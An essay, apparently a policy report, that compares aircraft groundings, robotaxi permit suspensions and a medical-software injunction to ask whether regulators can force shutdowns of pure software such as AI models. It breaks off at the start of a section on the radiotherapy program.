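# Can a regulator ground software? Enforced shutdowns of digital products, from aircraft orders to AI models

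## What it means to ground a product, and what counts as pure software

A safety authority grounds an aircraft type by forbidding every aircraft of that type to fly until its operators meet the authority's conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this to the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a cargo jet, in November 2025, the same week that one lost an engine on take-off and crashed. Software has no such settled practice, and the lack of one drew wide attention on 12 June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic that day to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to take both offline for everyone.

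Agencies and courts have ordered software stopped many times, but rarely under a standing safety power like the one the FAA used to ground the MD-11. Such a power is in law before the problem arises and is meant for that kind of problem. More often, agencies and courts have used laws written for other purposes, such as export control or consumer protection.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) comes closest to counting enforced shutdowns. It uses two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm by what, if anything, halted the system. The system was halted in 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76, agencies or other executive bodies ordered the halt in 58, and courts did in 41. The 58 include self-driving cars and the Boeing 737 MAX, so the number for software alone is smaller. Stops that quietly prevent harm seldom make the news, so they seldom enter the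 database.

### The parts of a grounding

A grounding is a public authority's binding order that a product already in use stop operating until its maker or operator meets stated conditions. Aviation law shows how much such an order requires to work.

Grounding a product starts with a legal power that already exists. When an aircraft crashes, for example, the U.S. Code already allows the head of the FAA to issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, with or without notice. The FAA must then open a formal proceeding about the emergency. In Perez's figures, the lack of such a power appears to be the usual obstacle for AI. In 632 of the incidents that nothing halted, a stop was possible but some element of it was missing, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority rather than technology. However, that result relies on a coding rule that automatically counted deepfakes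 and other AI-made content spreading on platforms as legal gaps. One of the two models cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

The power to ground a product also needs a trigger and a standard of proof that an authority can meet quickly. The FAA usually acts through an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule for an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. According to *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) in the eCFR, the online text of the federal rules, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks the condition is "likely to exist or develop" in others of the same design, so it doesn't need proof that the others are unsafe. Bloomberg Law reported in *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet's Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025) that the agency grounded the MD-11 while investigators were still asking why the engine had come off.

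Grounding every product of a type because one failed is open to challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a federal court blocked it. According to Perez, the judge faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Such a halt should be easier to justify for software than for rigs or even aircraft, because all copies of one version of a program are identical and share the same flaws. The harm a flaw does may still depend on settings, data and users.

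Someone must then be able to carry out the order. An airline complies with a directive by leaving its aircraft parked. With software, different firms may write the program, offer it to the public and run it on their computers, so the order has to reach a point of control, meaning a person or firm that can stop the software.

The scope of an order is which versions, users, functions and territory it covers, and what happens to work in progress. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the order that grounded the 737 MAX, let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. Airworthiness directives can also limit how aircraft operate without banning them from flying. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) argues for similar partial restrictions on AI models.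 A government could have a developer put one dangerous behaviour behind extra safeguards while repairing it, or restrict the most capable models to approved users. It would reserve full shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophe. That seems right as a default, but it assumes that the developer can separate the dangerous behaviour from the rest of the model, and whether that is technically possible depends on the case.

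An authority must also be able to tell whether anyone is disobeying. Under the directive rules, each flight of a non-compliant aircraft is a separate violation, and flights are hard to hide. A running program is harder to observe from outside. An inspector can try to log in to an online service, but a failed login does not prove that the firm has stopped running the program for itself or for chosen customers. Perez notes that even the EU's AI Act, which has parties notify one another when they suspend or correct a system, does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

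The last part of a grounding is the set of conditions for returning to service. The MD-11 directive forbade further flights until each operator had inspected its aircraft and made the necessary repairs. Operators may propose a better way to remove the danger, and may use it once the responsible FAA manager approves. Perez gives the example of the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents. The order set no date for the fleet's return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first; airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Laws about AI are weakest on this point. Of forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

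Other parts are unsettled for AI too. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would have the authority to order a shutdown, what it would cover and what standard of proof would justify it. According to an article in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks, the United States also has no standard process for judging the security risks of the most capable models. Any order against software can therefore be examined by asking which of the six parts (power, trigger, addressee, scope, compliance check, route back) existed when the order came, and which ones officials or the company had to improvise.

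### Measures that resemble a grounding

Much of what the press calls a ban or a shutdown is something else. The table uses the example of a receptionist at a clinic in Porto who speaks with patients through a translation service that runs on its maker's servers. It shows what she would find the morning after the authorities or the maker acted.

| Measure | Her service this morning | What would change that |
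|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Off, for every user within the order's scope | The maker meets the stated conditions |
| Fine | Works as before | Nothing needs to; the maker pays |
| Refusal of approval before launch | The current version works; the next one does not arrive | The authority approves the new version |
| Ban on new sales | Works for her; the clinic next door cannot sign up | The authority lifts the ban |
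| Geographic block | Off in Portugal, on in Spain | The authority lifts the block, or she connects through another country |
| Order to delete data or models | Off, if the maker has no other model to put behind it | The maker builds a new model from data it may lawfully use |
| Voluntary pause | Off | The maker decides to resume |

From the outside, a voluntary pause looks exactly like a grounding, but they differ in who may end them. UPS had already parked its MD-11s on Boeing's recommendation when the FAA acted, according to AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11*. After the directive, UPS could no longer choose to resume flights, and neither could FedEx or Western Global, which fly the same aircraft. Government pressure can make a pause harder to distinguish from a grounding. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed its GPT 5.6 model at the US government's request and under protest,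 though Perez found only voluntary agreements behind the request. That delay was a pause, and it took nothing away from the public because the model was not yet on general release.

A geographic block is harder to classify because aviation orders also have geographic limits. The FAA's order on the 737 MAX covered US airlines everywhere but other airlines only on US territory. However, an internet user can get around a block by appearing to be in another country, which an aircraft entering American airspace cannot do. The blocked program also keeps running on the same servers for everyone outside the country that blocked it. A block comes close to a grounding when the authority tells the maker what to fix before it will lift the block.

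A model destroyed under a deletion order cannot be repaired and returned to service, as a grounded product can. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, found in 2021 that the photo-app company Everalbum had trained face-recognition software on users' pictures without proper consent. It ordered the company to destroy the resulting models as well as the face data. Such an order can end a product, but it works as a penalty for how the maker built it. Compliance is also difficult to check. Perez points out that the FTC relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied.

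Recall is the most confusing term, because a recall may or may not stop a product from being used. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their automatic steering feature. Tesla sent out a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. The EU's AI Act defines recall to include "disabling the use" of a system that users already have. A recall that disables a system can amount to a grounding if the authority also sets out how the system may return to use.

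### Where pure software begins

Pure software is a program that acts only through data and does not itself move any machine, though people may act on its output. This definition excludes the code that adjusts an aircraft's tail in flight. An authority can stop that code by grounding the aircraft, which has a registration number, an owner and a physical location. Such cases show how a well-designed power to stop a product works, but not that a regulator can stop a program when there is no machine to ground.

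A dose calculator is closer to the border. It takes a patient's measurements and returns a number, which a nurse or physicist uses to set the equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a category for such programs. Its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* describes them as serving a medical purpose "without being part of a hardware medical device", and separates them from software built into a device. The calculator therefore counts as pure software, even though a wrong number can kill a patient. The nurse or physicist may offer little protection, because people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. If the hospital connects the calculator directly to the pump, so that no one sets the dose by hand, the program becomes part of a machine.

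A chatbot produces text and is pure software by any definition, but it can still be physically harmful. Among the incidents where Perez found that the technical means to stop the system was missing, 51 involved physical harm. Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18 of these, mostly through self-harm or medical advice.

AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks, are harder to classify. Perez distinguishes the model, which only emits a request, such as to send an email, from the ordinary program around it, which holds the email account and sends the message. An agent that books flights, pays bills and deletes files is still acting through data. An agent that runs an oven or an industrial controller is acting on a physical machine, but someone can cut the connection to that machine, and what remains is pure software.

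### Who can switch it off

Pure software reaches people in different ways, and the way decides who holds the switch.

Hosted software runs on computers that belong to its provider or to a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet. The provider can stop it for everyone at once without their cooperation. This makes it the easiest kind of software to ground, perhaps easier than an aircraft type, whose many operators must each obey. One service may still depend on several firms. The translation service in Porto might rent its language model from a second company and its servers from a third, and any of the three could shut it off, with different effects on other customers. A single shutoff may not be enough to stop an agent. Perez warns that if the model's provider cuts it off, the surrounding program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued, and the cutoff would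 not undo messages and payments already sent.

Installed software is a copy on the user's machine. The maker may keep some control over it through an update server or a licence check, and the Tesla recall shows how far that control can extend when the machines are online and accept updates. Without such a link, the maker's consent to an order changes little, because the people who run the machines have to remove the program themselves. The authority must either have power over them or persuade them. An app store can withhold new downloads, but copies already on devices generally keep working.

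An open-weight model is the hardest product to ground. Its maker publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them without contacting the maker again. An authority can order a company that offers the model as an online service to stop, as it could with any hosted model. It can also order a download site to remove the file, though none of the forty instruments in Perez's survey is addressed to sites that distribute models. Neither order affects the copies that people already hold. As Perez observes, weights are quick to copy, and further training can make a descendant of the model difficult to recognise, so an inspector might not be able to identify a forbidden model. If the Porto service ran on open weights, the authority could take it offline, and a clinic with some technical skill could be using the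 same model to translate on its own computer the next day.

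## Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 software order

Regulators can easily count aircraft, something nobody can do with copies of an open-weight model. When the United States let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) put the fleet at 72 aircraft on the US register and 390 worldwide, and listed the operators by name, including American Airlines and Samoa Airways.

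Authorities have twice in recent years stopped airliners from flying because of faulty flight software. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. In November 2025, they barred thousands of Airbus A320s from flying until airlines replaced one version of the flight software.

### Permission to fly

An aircraft needs two approvals before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. US law forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate in force, so the FAA can stop an aircraft by limiting that certificate. Most software needs no permission to run, though some authorities require permits for driverless cars.

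The maker's duties continue after certification. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder of a type certificate must report defects it learns of, design a correction for any unsafe condition, and build that correction into later aircraft. Operators are responsible for the aircraft already in use.

Responsibility is also split between countries. The FAA oversees the design of Boeing aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for Airbus. Each warns other authorities of dangers it finds, but every country decides whether the aircraft on its register may fly.

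The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order. It can issue one sooner than an airworthiness directive because the order requires only an emergency, not a finding that the product is unsafe. The FAA warned in the order that an airline could lose its operating certificate for disobeying, and that individuals and small businesses faced penalties of up to $13,333 per flight. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the aircraft stayed on the ground in the meantime.

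### How a sensor reading brought down two aircraft

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, mounted higher and farther forward. In some extreme manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, the engines' size and position make the pilot's control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing corrected the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) rose too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

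The aircraft carries two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. In a review published when it lifted the grounding, the FAA (2020) explained how a wrong reading could overwhelm a crew:

1. A falsely high reading made MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong, moving the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.
2. The pilot could interrupt the push with an electric switch on the control wheel. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed again five seconds later.
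3. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already stood. After several pushes, pulling back on the column could no longer raise the nose.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's angle-of-attack sensor. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the Ethiopian plane's left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to warn its pilots of such a disagreement, but because of an error, the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

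Between the two crashes, the FAA let the fleet keep flying. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the stabilizer moved on its own, and it also instructed Boeing to address the software. The agency concluded that an average crew could cope, partly because a different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air jet's previous flight, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely.

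The measure failed when the Ethiopian crew carried out the checklist and switched off the motor but then could not move the stabilizer with the manual wheel, according to the preliminary accident report that EASA summarises. The case is a warning about the partial restrictions that the Center for Data Innovation prefers for AI models. If a restriction leaves the fault in place and relies on people to handle it, safety depends on how they react.

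### China, Europe and then the United States

China acted first. On 11 March its regulator told domestic airlines to stop commercial flights of the 737-8, the model in both crashes, by 6 p.m. local time, according to Reuters' *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes* (2019). The deadline was about 28 hours after the Ethiopian crash. The regulator had little evidence about the cause, but it pointed out that both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed during take-off, which gave the accidents "some degree of similarity", as quoted in DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Flights would resume once the regulator was convinced the model was safe.

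EASA followed the next day, effective from 19:00 UTC. It issued one directive for the European fleet and another for foreign airlines flying into, within or out of the EU. In the second, EASA (2019) reasoned that at such an early stage "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events."

That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that more than 40 countries had already taken the aircraft out of service. Canada and the United States grounded it on 13 March.

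Two pieces of evidence changed the FAA's mind. The first was a satellite record of the Ethiopian aircraft's flight path, which the FAA received on 11 March. Elwell called the initial data "very raw and very hard to interpret", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Analysts refined the data until the early hours of 13 March, when the track looked close to Lion Air's. The second was wreckage examined that day, which indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. Even then, the FAA referred in its order only to "the possibility of a shared cause" that needed further investigation.

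The authorities therefore differed mainly in how they handled uncertainty. China and EASA stopped the aircraft because they could not rule out a common cause, whereas the FAA waited for positive evidence of one. The FAA's approach has some merit. An order backed by evidence is easier to defend in court, as the blocked drilling halt of 2010 suggests, and an authority that grounded aircraft after every unexplained crash would do so often. But the FAA already knew from the Lion Air investigation that a single bad sensor could make this aircraft dive. After the loss of a second new 737 MAX in less than five months, caution justified a few days of cancelled flights. No 737 MAX crashed in the two days between the Chinese and American orders, so the delay did less harm than the decision in November 2018 to keep the fleet flying.

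### Twenty months on the ground

The emergency order was to last until the FAA judged it no longer necessary, and it did not specify what Boeing had to repair. Fixing a stopped product often requires running it, and the order allowed for this. It permitted flights without passengers to places of storage or repair, and it let the FAA issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test changes in the air.

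A later directive set the conditions for the aircraft's return to service. The FAA proposed it in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions, including from victims' families, pilots' unions and foreign authorities. It approved the changed design on 17 November and the next day issued the directive and lifted the emergency order.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires complete replacement of the software in the flight-control computers. The new MCAS compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight. It can push the nose down only once per high-angle event, and only as far as the pilot can counter with the column alone. The two flight-control computers also check each other and stop false commands to the stabilizer.

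Software was only part of the repair. Reviewers found that wires leading to the stabilizer ran so close together that damage to one bundle could move the stabilizer, and the directive required operators to separate them. Each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a flight to confirm that it was ready for service. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures, and US airline pilots had to complete special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the procedures with airline pilots before approving them. A separate board, which included experts from the US Air Force and NASA, examined the redesign of MCAS. The FAA estimated its own work at more than 60,000 hours.

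Removing MCAS without an equivalent replacement would have left the 737 MAX in breach of the rules on how its controls must feel, and Boeing did not propose one. EASA's test flights did confirm that the aircraft stays stable and can land safely without MCAS. There was also no approved earlier version of the 737 MAX to go back to.

The American decision did not clear the 737 MAX to fly in other countries. EASA did its own review and set its conditions for Europe in January 2021. It barred the plane from certain routes that require especially accurate navigation, because Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect flights on those routes and EASA's own simulator tests left doubts.

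### What certification had missed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after certification had failed. The FAA may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and it had delegated part of the 737 MAX's original approval to Boeing. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure rather than a hazardous or catastrophic one, which allowed it to do a less rigorous analysis. Boeing also did not advise airlines to train pilots on MCAS or on how to override it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. When the FAA reviewed the redesigned aircraft for approval, it made every finding of compliance itself.

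Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because EASA missed the danger too. It had concentrated on features that others flagged as new, and nobody had adequately presented MCAS as either new or critical. EASA later traced the failure to weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment and in Boeing's assumptions about how crews would react. Both authorities relied heavily on Boeing to identify what needed scrutiny. If a manufacturer misjudges a danger, regulators may not use their power to ground aircraft until after people have died.

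### The A320 order of November 2025

Airbus found the danger before any crash. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself. The autopilot stayed on, and the loss of height was brief and limited. Airbus investigated and suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. EASA attributed the weakness to a software update.

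On 28 November Airbus sent instructions to operators, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. The agency acted on only one incident and a preliminary assessment that the computer was a "possible contributing factor". That was enough because, in the worst case, the computer might move the elevator so sharply that the aircraft exceeded its structural limits.

The FAA also acted that day. Under an agreement with the EU, it adopted EASA's requirements with a few exceptions instead of repeating the investigation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) explains that the order bound each US operator on receipt, although the FAA did not publish the rule and invite public comment until January. The FAA could follow at once because EASA, the authority responsible for the A320's design, had acted first, whereas in 2019 other countries acted before the FAA, which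 was responsible for the design of the 737 MAX.

Operators had to replace the computer's L104 version with the earlier L103+ before the next flight, though they could make up to three short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that the software change took a few hours at most and that airlines could do it between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

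According to the news reports, about 6,000 aircraft were affected worldwide. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 aircraft, and the FAA expected about 550 of them to need work. It estimated that the work would take three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255 each and $140,250 in total, excluding parts.

ch-aviation noted that the A320 types "have not been grounded", since aircraft with a sound computer kept flying. But an aircraft with the faulty version could not carry passengers until someone had changed it, so for that aircraft the order was a grounding. EASA had grounded a configuration and left the rest of the type alone.

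The A320 returned faster than the 737 MAX mainly because a usable replacement already existed. Airlines could reinstall L103+ while Airbus and EASA developed a longer-term solution. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and also accepted other suitable versions. A software company could offer a regulator the same remedy if it keeps an earlier version without the fault ready to reinstall.

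### The machine around the program

Software was a cause and part of the remedy in both cases. The A320 directive comes especially close to an order against a program, because it prohibits one version and requires another. But its legal force came from rules on operating aircraft. EASA listed the forbidden computers by part number and the affected aircraft by model, and EU law bars anyone from operating an aircraft in breach of a directive that applies to it. An engineer could still run the prohibited version, L104, on a test bench without breaking the order.

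A regulator could copy much of that directive for software that does not control a machine. It could name the faulty version, approve a replacement and forbid use until the change is made. But it would have no registered and certified machine to attach the order to.

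## Automated vehicles: the suspensions of Uber and Cruise

A driverless taxi is a registered vehicle, but in California the company behind its software holds the permission to run it without a driver. When the state suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, Cruise lost the right to let its software drive alone. It could still run its cars with a safety driver, a person at the wheel ready to take over. Other people kept driving the Chevrolet Bolt, the electric car on which Cruise had based its fleet.

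### Permits and recalls

In the United States, the states license drivers, and some also require a company to get a permit before its cars drive themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately approves passenger service, so the two agencies' powers overlap, as the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out.

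A deployment permit sets out where and how the cars may operate. Under rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, a company must ask before it adds a type of road, a new area or another vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The list does not include new software versions. Unlike the A320 directive, which banned one version by name, a California permit covers whatever version the company is running. Suspending the permit therefore stops every version, and the company cannot get round the order by changing the program slightly.

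The federal government's main power is the recall. Carmakers certify their own cars and need no federal approval before selling them. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency behind the Tesla recall of 2023, and repair the cars for free. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. A recall does not by itself take cars off the road, and the repair may be a software update, as it was for Tesla.

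California's DMV may immediately suspend a permit for any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. The state can therefore stop the cars based on the federal finding of a defect, without investigating the defect from the beginning.

### Uber in Arizona

In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat at the wheel. California's DMV had no permit to suspend, so it revoked the registrations of the 16 cars. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had invited self-driving companies and imposed few requirements on them.

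On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. Federal accident investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

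Uber halted its tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Ducey wrote to its chief executive that he had directed the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing in Arizona. Because Uber had already stopped, the order only prevented Uber from choosing when to resume, as with the MD-11s at UPS.

Ducey accused Uber of failing to put public safety first, but he did not specify a repair or a test that would let the company resume testing. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May, started again in Pennsylvania in December and sold its self-driving unit two years later. Arizona had stopped the tests without a permit system like California's, but the suspension applied only in Arizona.

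### Cruise in San Francisco

California's rules already provided the power to order a suspension and a procedure for doing so when a Cruise car injured a pedestrian at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), another vehicle hit her in a crosswalk and she fell into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

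Engineers hired by Cruise later concluded that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic is usually sensible.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. By the DMV's account, the video it saw ended at the first stop and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. A law firm it hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered in some meetings and staff had relied on the video instead of telling officials about the dragging.

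On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Its order gave two grounds for suspending the deployment permit:

- The vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation", judging by how this one had performed.
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the DMV to judge the vehicles in time.

Either ground would have allowed an immediate suspension. The DMV wrote only that the second movement "may have caused" further injury and that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, which is close to the FAA's "possibility of a shared cause" in 2019. Generalizing from one car to the rest was sounder than generalizing from one oil rig to the others had been in 2010, because the cars ran the same driving software.

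The suspension took effect at once, but it came 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV had the full video. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in the meantime. An immediate suspension avoids the delay of notice and hearings, but the authority still has to find out what happened and may depend on the company for that information.

Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request. Requesting one would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit. There was "no set time" for the suspension to end, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies. The permit for testing with a safety driver stayed in force, so Cruise could still test repairs, as Boeing could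 with experimental flights of the 737 MAX.

All six parts of a grounding were therefore in place before the crash, though the route back was the vaguest. The DMV had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement, but the order did not specify the performance required.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. The recall dealt with the dragging but could not resolve the DMV's complaint about Cruise's honesty, and the suspension continued.

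Cruise's chief executive resigned that month, and the company later laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the technology into driver assistance for ordinary cars. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits in California, so its robotaxis had been out of their main market for more than a year. General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was probably not the only reason for the decision.

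### Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026

Suspending a permit is a severe response to a fault that appears only in some conditions. In August 2023, after crashes, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a power to impose such limits, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles may drive.

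The DMV used a limit of this kind against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve its software. *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran) reports that the company recalled 3,871 cars over the problem in June. Waymo returned to the freeways in late July, after saying it had updated the software.

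The repair was not good enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, forcing an officer to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes its finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones. The 2026 rules also require an "imminent hazard" for an immediate restriction, so the DMV probably used that power.

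Waymo could keep carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. To get the ban lifted, it must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV gave no timetable, and as of early December, more than three weeks later, there was no report that it had lifted the ban.

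This order is more instructive than the Cruise suspension in one respect, because Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo can resume them there once it is satisfied with its own repair, but in Los Angeles it must also satisfy the DMV. Events since July are a good argument for requiring the regulator's approval, although the DMV also mentioned "prior restrictions" after the May incidents, so Waymo's return in the summer may not have been its decision alone.

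The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if riders switch to human-driven cars for freeway trips, because the driverless cars may be safer. Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Route 101 incident injured no one. But Waymo's figure covers driverless miles in general, so it does not show how much danger the cars pose to a road crew working in a closed lane.

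The restriction keeps Waymo's cars off the freeway, so they cannot drive into freeway construction. The FAA's first response to the 737 MAX, by contrast, relied on pilots to handle the fault. Waymo can comply because it can program its cars to avoid particular roads, but a chatbot's dangerous behaviour may not be confined to situations that its developer can block in the same way.

### When stopping is the danger

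China's main robotaxi suspension of 2026 followed a system failure in Wuhan. In March, about 100 of the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxis there suddenly halted, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

Bloomberg News reported in April that the authorities had suspended Baidu's Wuhan service while they investigated, and had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Bloomberg cited unnamed people and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The legal basis and duration are therefore unclear. Only the Wuhan suspension resembles a grounding, because the licence freeze kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities but did not take existing fleets off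 the road.

A shutdown order that made every driverless car stop where it was could have the same effect as the failure in Wuhan. California's new rules avoid this in emergencies by letting local officials electronically close an area to driverless cars. Companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of the message. The 737 MAX order similarly let aircraft already in the air finish their flights.

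### What the road supplied

California's permits come closer to giving a regulator power over software than an aircraft type certificate does, because they apply to a company and the driving system it runs. But the state could enforce them only because that system drove cars on public roads.

California had jurisdiction because Cruise's vehicles drove on public roads. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) prohibits operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads except as state law and the DMV's rules permit. That prohibition does not cover simulators or private test tracks, so Cruise could have run the same software on simulated streets the day after its suspension.

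The incidents also had witnesses because the cars drove in public. Another agency told the DMV about the dragging, and a video of the Interstate 280 incident spread widely before the public knew of the order against Waymo. When a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice in private, there may be no bystander to report it.

Enforcement was simpler too. Anyone can see a driverless car on a freeway, and police can note its licence plate or impound it. The DMV's rules also require the cars to record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. A regulator of online services could require similar records.

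California also has rules for driverless cars that private owners will buy. Makers must tell buyers that they can use the car only while the maker of its driving system holds a valid permit. They must also prevent the system from driving on public roads until the car has installed the available updates. A regulator could apply both rules to other installed software if the maker can still reach the copies it has sold.

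## Radiotherapy planning software: the US injunction against Multidata

The closest early match to a safety shutdown of pure software is a US court order of May 2003 against Multidata Systems International, a small company in St. Louis. Hospitals used its program to calculate how long a radiotherapy machine should irradiate a cancer patient. The program did not control the machine. A physicist copied the treatment time from a printout into the patient's chart, which other staff followed when treating the patient.

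Multidata's radiotherapy planning software calculated wrong treatment times at a hospital in Panama, and patients died. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, later obtained an injunction that stopped the company from making and selling its products. Hospitals could apparently keep using the copies they had.

### How the program doubled the dose

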